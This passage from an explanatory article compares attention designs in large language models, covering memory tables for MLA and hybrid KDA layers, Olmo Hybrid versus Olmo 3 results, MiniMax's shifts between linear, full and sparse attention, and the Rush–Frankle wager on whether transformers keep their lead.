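On long texts this ratio approaches 4, so the hybrid uses nearly 75% less memory. The two designs use the same amount at $n=s/c$ tokens, and the hybrid uses more below that.

In K3, $c$ is only 1,152 bytes because the model's attention layers use multi-head latent attention (MLA), a method from DeepSeek. MLA stores one short vector per token, shared by all heads, and reconstructs each head's key and value from it. A KDA layer's state takes about 3.4 million bytes at 16 bits per number. The table shows the memory for one text in gibibytes (GiB, about a billion bytes).

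| Context (tokens) | 93 MLA layers | 24 MLA and 69 KDA layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 8,192 | 0.82 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| 131,072 | 13.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 1,048,576 | 104.6 | 27.2 | 3.8 |

The designs use equal memory at about 2,900 tokens, or roughly twice that if the server stores the recurrent matrices at 32 bits. MLA saves far more memory than the recurrent layers do. An attention layer that stored a separate key and value for each of the 96 heads would need 43 times as much memory per token as one with MLA.

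With a less compressed kind of attention, the hybrid starts saving memory at a shorter context. *Olmo Hybrid* gives 128 MiB for an attention layer over 32,000 tokens when heads share keys and values in groups, and 1.05 MiB for a Gated DeltaNet layer. Four layers, three of them recurrent, would then need 131 MiB instead of 512, and the hybrid would use less memory beyond about 270 tokens. But Olmo 3, the transformer the hybrid is based on, already limits three layers in four to the last 4,096 tokens. Each of those layers takes 16 MiB, which brings four layers to 176 MiB, so replacing the limited layers with recurrent ones saves only about a quarter of the memory.

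*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model that kept full attention in every layer. Its published dimensions imply that the largest version stores 244 KiB per token, nine times as much as K3, even though K3 has about seven times as many weights. At 512,000 tokens, the longest context in its training, it stores about 122 GiB for a single text.

### Hybrids and transformers at equal compute

The most detailed comparison these developers have published is between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, a transformer. Both models have about 7 billion weights and were trained in nearly the same way. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer training tokens and its accuracy on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer. Since the two models use about the same compute per token, the transformer needed about 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss and 2.0 times as much to reach the same accuracy.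 In smaller, fully controlled experiments, hybrids also needed fewer tokens than transformers.

After pretraining on 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid scored higher in mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) but lower in programming (17.1 against 19.6). After further training on selected data, it led in every area of the team's main test suite. The next table shows scores on RULER, the test of retrieval from long texts. YaRN and DroPE both prepare a model for longer contexts, and DroPE removes the position encoding.

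| Model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

The hybrid led by 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens, but by only 6.0 when both models used YaRN. The transformer retrieved slightly better on short texts. Both models used full attention in a quarter of their layers. In the rest, the hybrid had Gated DeltaNet layers where the transformer had sliding-window layers, which reach only nearby tokens, so the comparison doesn't test recurrence against full attention. It shows that full attention works better combined with recurrent layers than with sliding-window layers, at least at this size.

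The other developers' results are harder to interpret. *Kimi Linear* reports that its hybrid outperformed full attention in fair comparisons on short contexts, on long contexts and in reinforcement learning. Kimi K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, but that figure reflects every change between the two models, including a different feed-forward design. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet with KDA in models of 5 to 15 billion weights lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. Both are recurrent layers, so this result doesn't show how either compares with attention.

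Most of these comparisons don't include a pure recurrent model. Waleffe and colleagues included one, pure Mamba-2, in their test at 8 billion weights, and the hybrid beat both it and the transformer.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax has tried linear, full and sparse attention in its large models. 李 (2026), in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, reports that the company originally wanted to rely much more on linear attention. A purely linear model with about 15 billion weights came close to a transformer, but larger ones had trouble retrieving exact details from long texts. The team therefore added one full attention layer after every seven linear ones. It ran about 3,700 pretraining experiments before training MiniMax-01, which has 456 billion weights.

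This is good evidence that large models need some lookup by content, because MiniMax had strong reasons to leave attention out. It had put most of its research resources into the linear design, and tests on small models had not clearly revealed a problem.

Its next series of models began with the same kind of hybrid, but in October 2025 MiniMax (2025) explained why M2 used full attention throughout. The head of M2's pretraining, Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, gives three main reasons:

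- **Hidden weaknesses.** The hybrid had matched full attention on the standard tests of the time. At larger scale it turned out to be clearly worse at reasoning that connects several pieces of information. The team designed new measurements for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but they could not know whether other weaknesses remained.
- **Immature software.** Many linear layers spend much of their time waiting for memory, even in training. They are also more sensitive to rounding errors, which had caused serious problems in the reinforcement learning of an earlier model.
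- **A failed alternative.** The team also took a model with full attention and trained it further with attention to nearby tokens in some of its layers. Its performance dropped noticeably as contexts grew longer.

Sun blames the last failure on induction heads and similar retrieval heads, which form early in pretraining and change little afterwards. This explanation fits what Olsson and colleagues observed, but the post contains no measurements, so outsiders cannot judge how large any of these losses were.

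Sun calls the search for alternatives to full attention "a race to save compute" and expects linear and sparse attention to become worthwhile as contexts grow. He does not argue that full attention is the better design in principle. MiniMax left full attention again in June 2026 with M3, which is meant for agents. Agents are models that work through many steps and accumulate web pages, code and error messages, so full attention requires a lot of computation. By the company's figures, M3 needs about a twentieth of its predecessor's computation per token at a million tokens.

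### Sparse attention

M3 uses sparse attention. A small component, the indexer, first gives every earlier token or block of tokens a rough relevance score. The layer then applies ordinary attention only to the highest-scoring ones. Unlike a recurrent layer, a sparse attention layer still has the original keys and values, or compressed versions of them, and selects among them after the query is known. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports that in tests at a million tokens, MiniMax's version read the prompt 9.7 times as fast and generated text 15.6 times as fast.

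DeepSeek took a different route to sparse attention. It first compressed keys and values with MLA, then added sparse selection, and then compressed sequences of tokens. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, some layers also reuse the keys, values and selections from earlier layers. These changes reduce the compute and memory that attention needs without replacing it.

GLM-5.3-Flash combines the two approaches, using Moonshot AI's KDA in 34 layers and DeepSeek's sparse attention in the other 11. According to Z.ai figures cited by Featherless, which hosts the model, it reduces attention computation by a factor of 3.0 and memory for keys and values by a factor of 4.4 compared with GLM-5.3. At a million tokens, even the indexer becomes a bottleneck because it still scores the whole text, so Z.ai merges every four of the indexer's keys into one.

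Alibaba first trained Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with full attention in one layer of four, then replaced it with sparse attention during continued pretraining, according to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026). The finished model beat its much larger predecessor on 8 of 14 tests and trailed it by at most 2.6 points on the others. MiniMax had failed with a similar late conversion, but to sliding windows, which cut off distant tokens regardless of their content. One would expect this contrast if the ability to select distant tokens by content matters most, but it is weak evidence because the two models differed in many other ways.

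### What these choices can show

Developers with large budgets and strong reasons to cut costs have replaced three-quarters of a model's attention layers with recurrence, and some have made the rest sparse. So a leading open model does not need full attention in any layer. But all 11 models on Tan and colleagues' list still retrieve from stored tokens, which supports the view that some lookup by content is necessary at this scale.

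The count overstates how much independent evidence there is, because developers copy each other. Z.ai took its recurrent layer from Moonshot AI, and AliceAI's developers adopted the same one. The three-to-one ratio appears in models from Alibaba, Moonshot AI and the Allen Institute, and in *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026), whose less compute-intensive layers are not recurrent. The K2-Horizon team copied the depth, width and number of heads of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3, as "established architectural baselines". Such copying is sensible when a full-scale experiment costs millions of dollars, but it can keep an early design in use without a fresh comparison.

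Attention is also easier to support in serving software. When a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one, a server can reuse the stored keys and values up to the point where the texts differ. A recurrent layer's state mixes all its tokens together, so the server can resume only from a point where it saved the state. According to Kimi (2026), more than 90% of the input in coding work is reused text, for which Kimi charges a tenth of the normal price. Moonshot AI had to write new software to make this reuse work with KDA. Smaller developers may keep attention simply because they cannot afford such work.

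The models also handle longer texts than those of 2017. Vaswani and colleagues translated sentences of about 25 tokens, and the first GPT processed texts of a few hundred. At those lengths, K3's hybrid design would use more memory than attention alone, and comparing positions took up little of a transformer's arithmetic. The memory and arithmetic that long contexts require are therefore a good reason to replace attention layers now, but they could not have determined the earlier choice between transformers and LSTMs.

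Rankings of finished models are a poor test of their layers because the models also differ in training data and size. The best models may also be missing from the list. When Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, its developers conceded that it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the layers of these models.

### The wager between Rush and Frankle

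Machine learning researchers Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle have a public bet on whether transformers will keep their lead. The proposition, as quoted in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, is that on 1 January 2027 "a Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks. Frankle bet that it will, and Rush that it won't.

The bet was still open in early December 2026. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, Frankle's chance of winning was 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. One trader had dropped a bet on Rush because he expected researchers to turn from new architectures to better reinforcement learning. Forecasters were much more confident on a similar question at Metaculus (2024), another forecasting site, putting the probability at 98% in October 2025, though only 19 people had taken part.

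Much of the remaining doubt is probably about what "Transformer-like" means. A trader on Manifold asked how a hybrid such as Jamba, which combines Mamba with attention, would count. If hybrids count, Frankle has almost certainly won, since every leading model whose layers are public retrieves stored tokens by content and keeps most of the transformer block. If a model with recurrence in three-quarters of its layers does not count, the result depends on what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use, which they have not disclosed.
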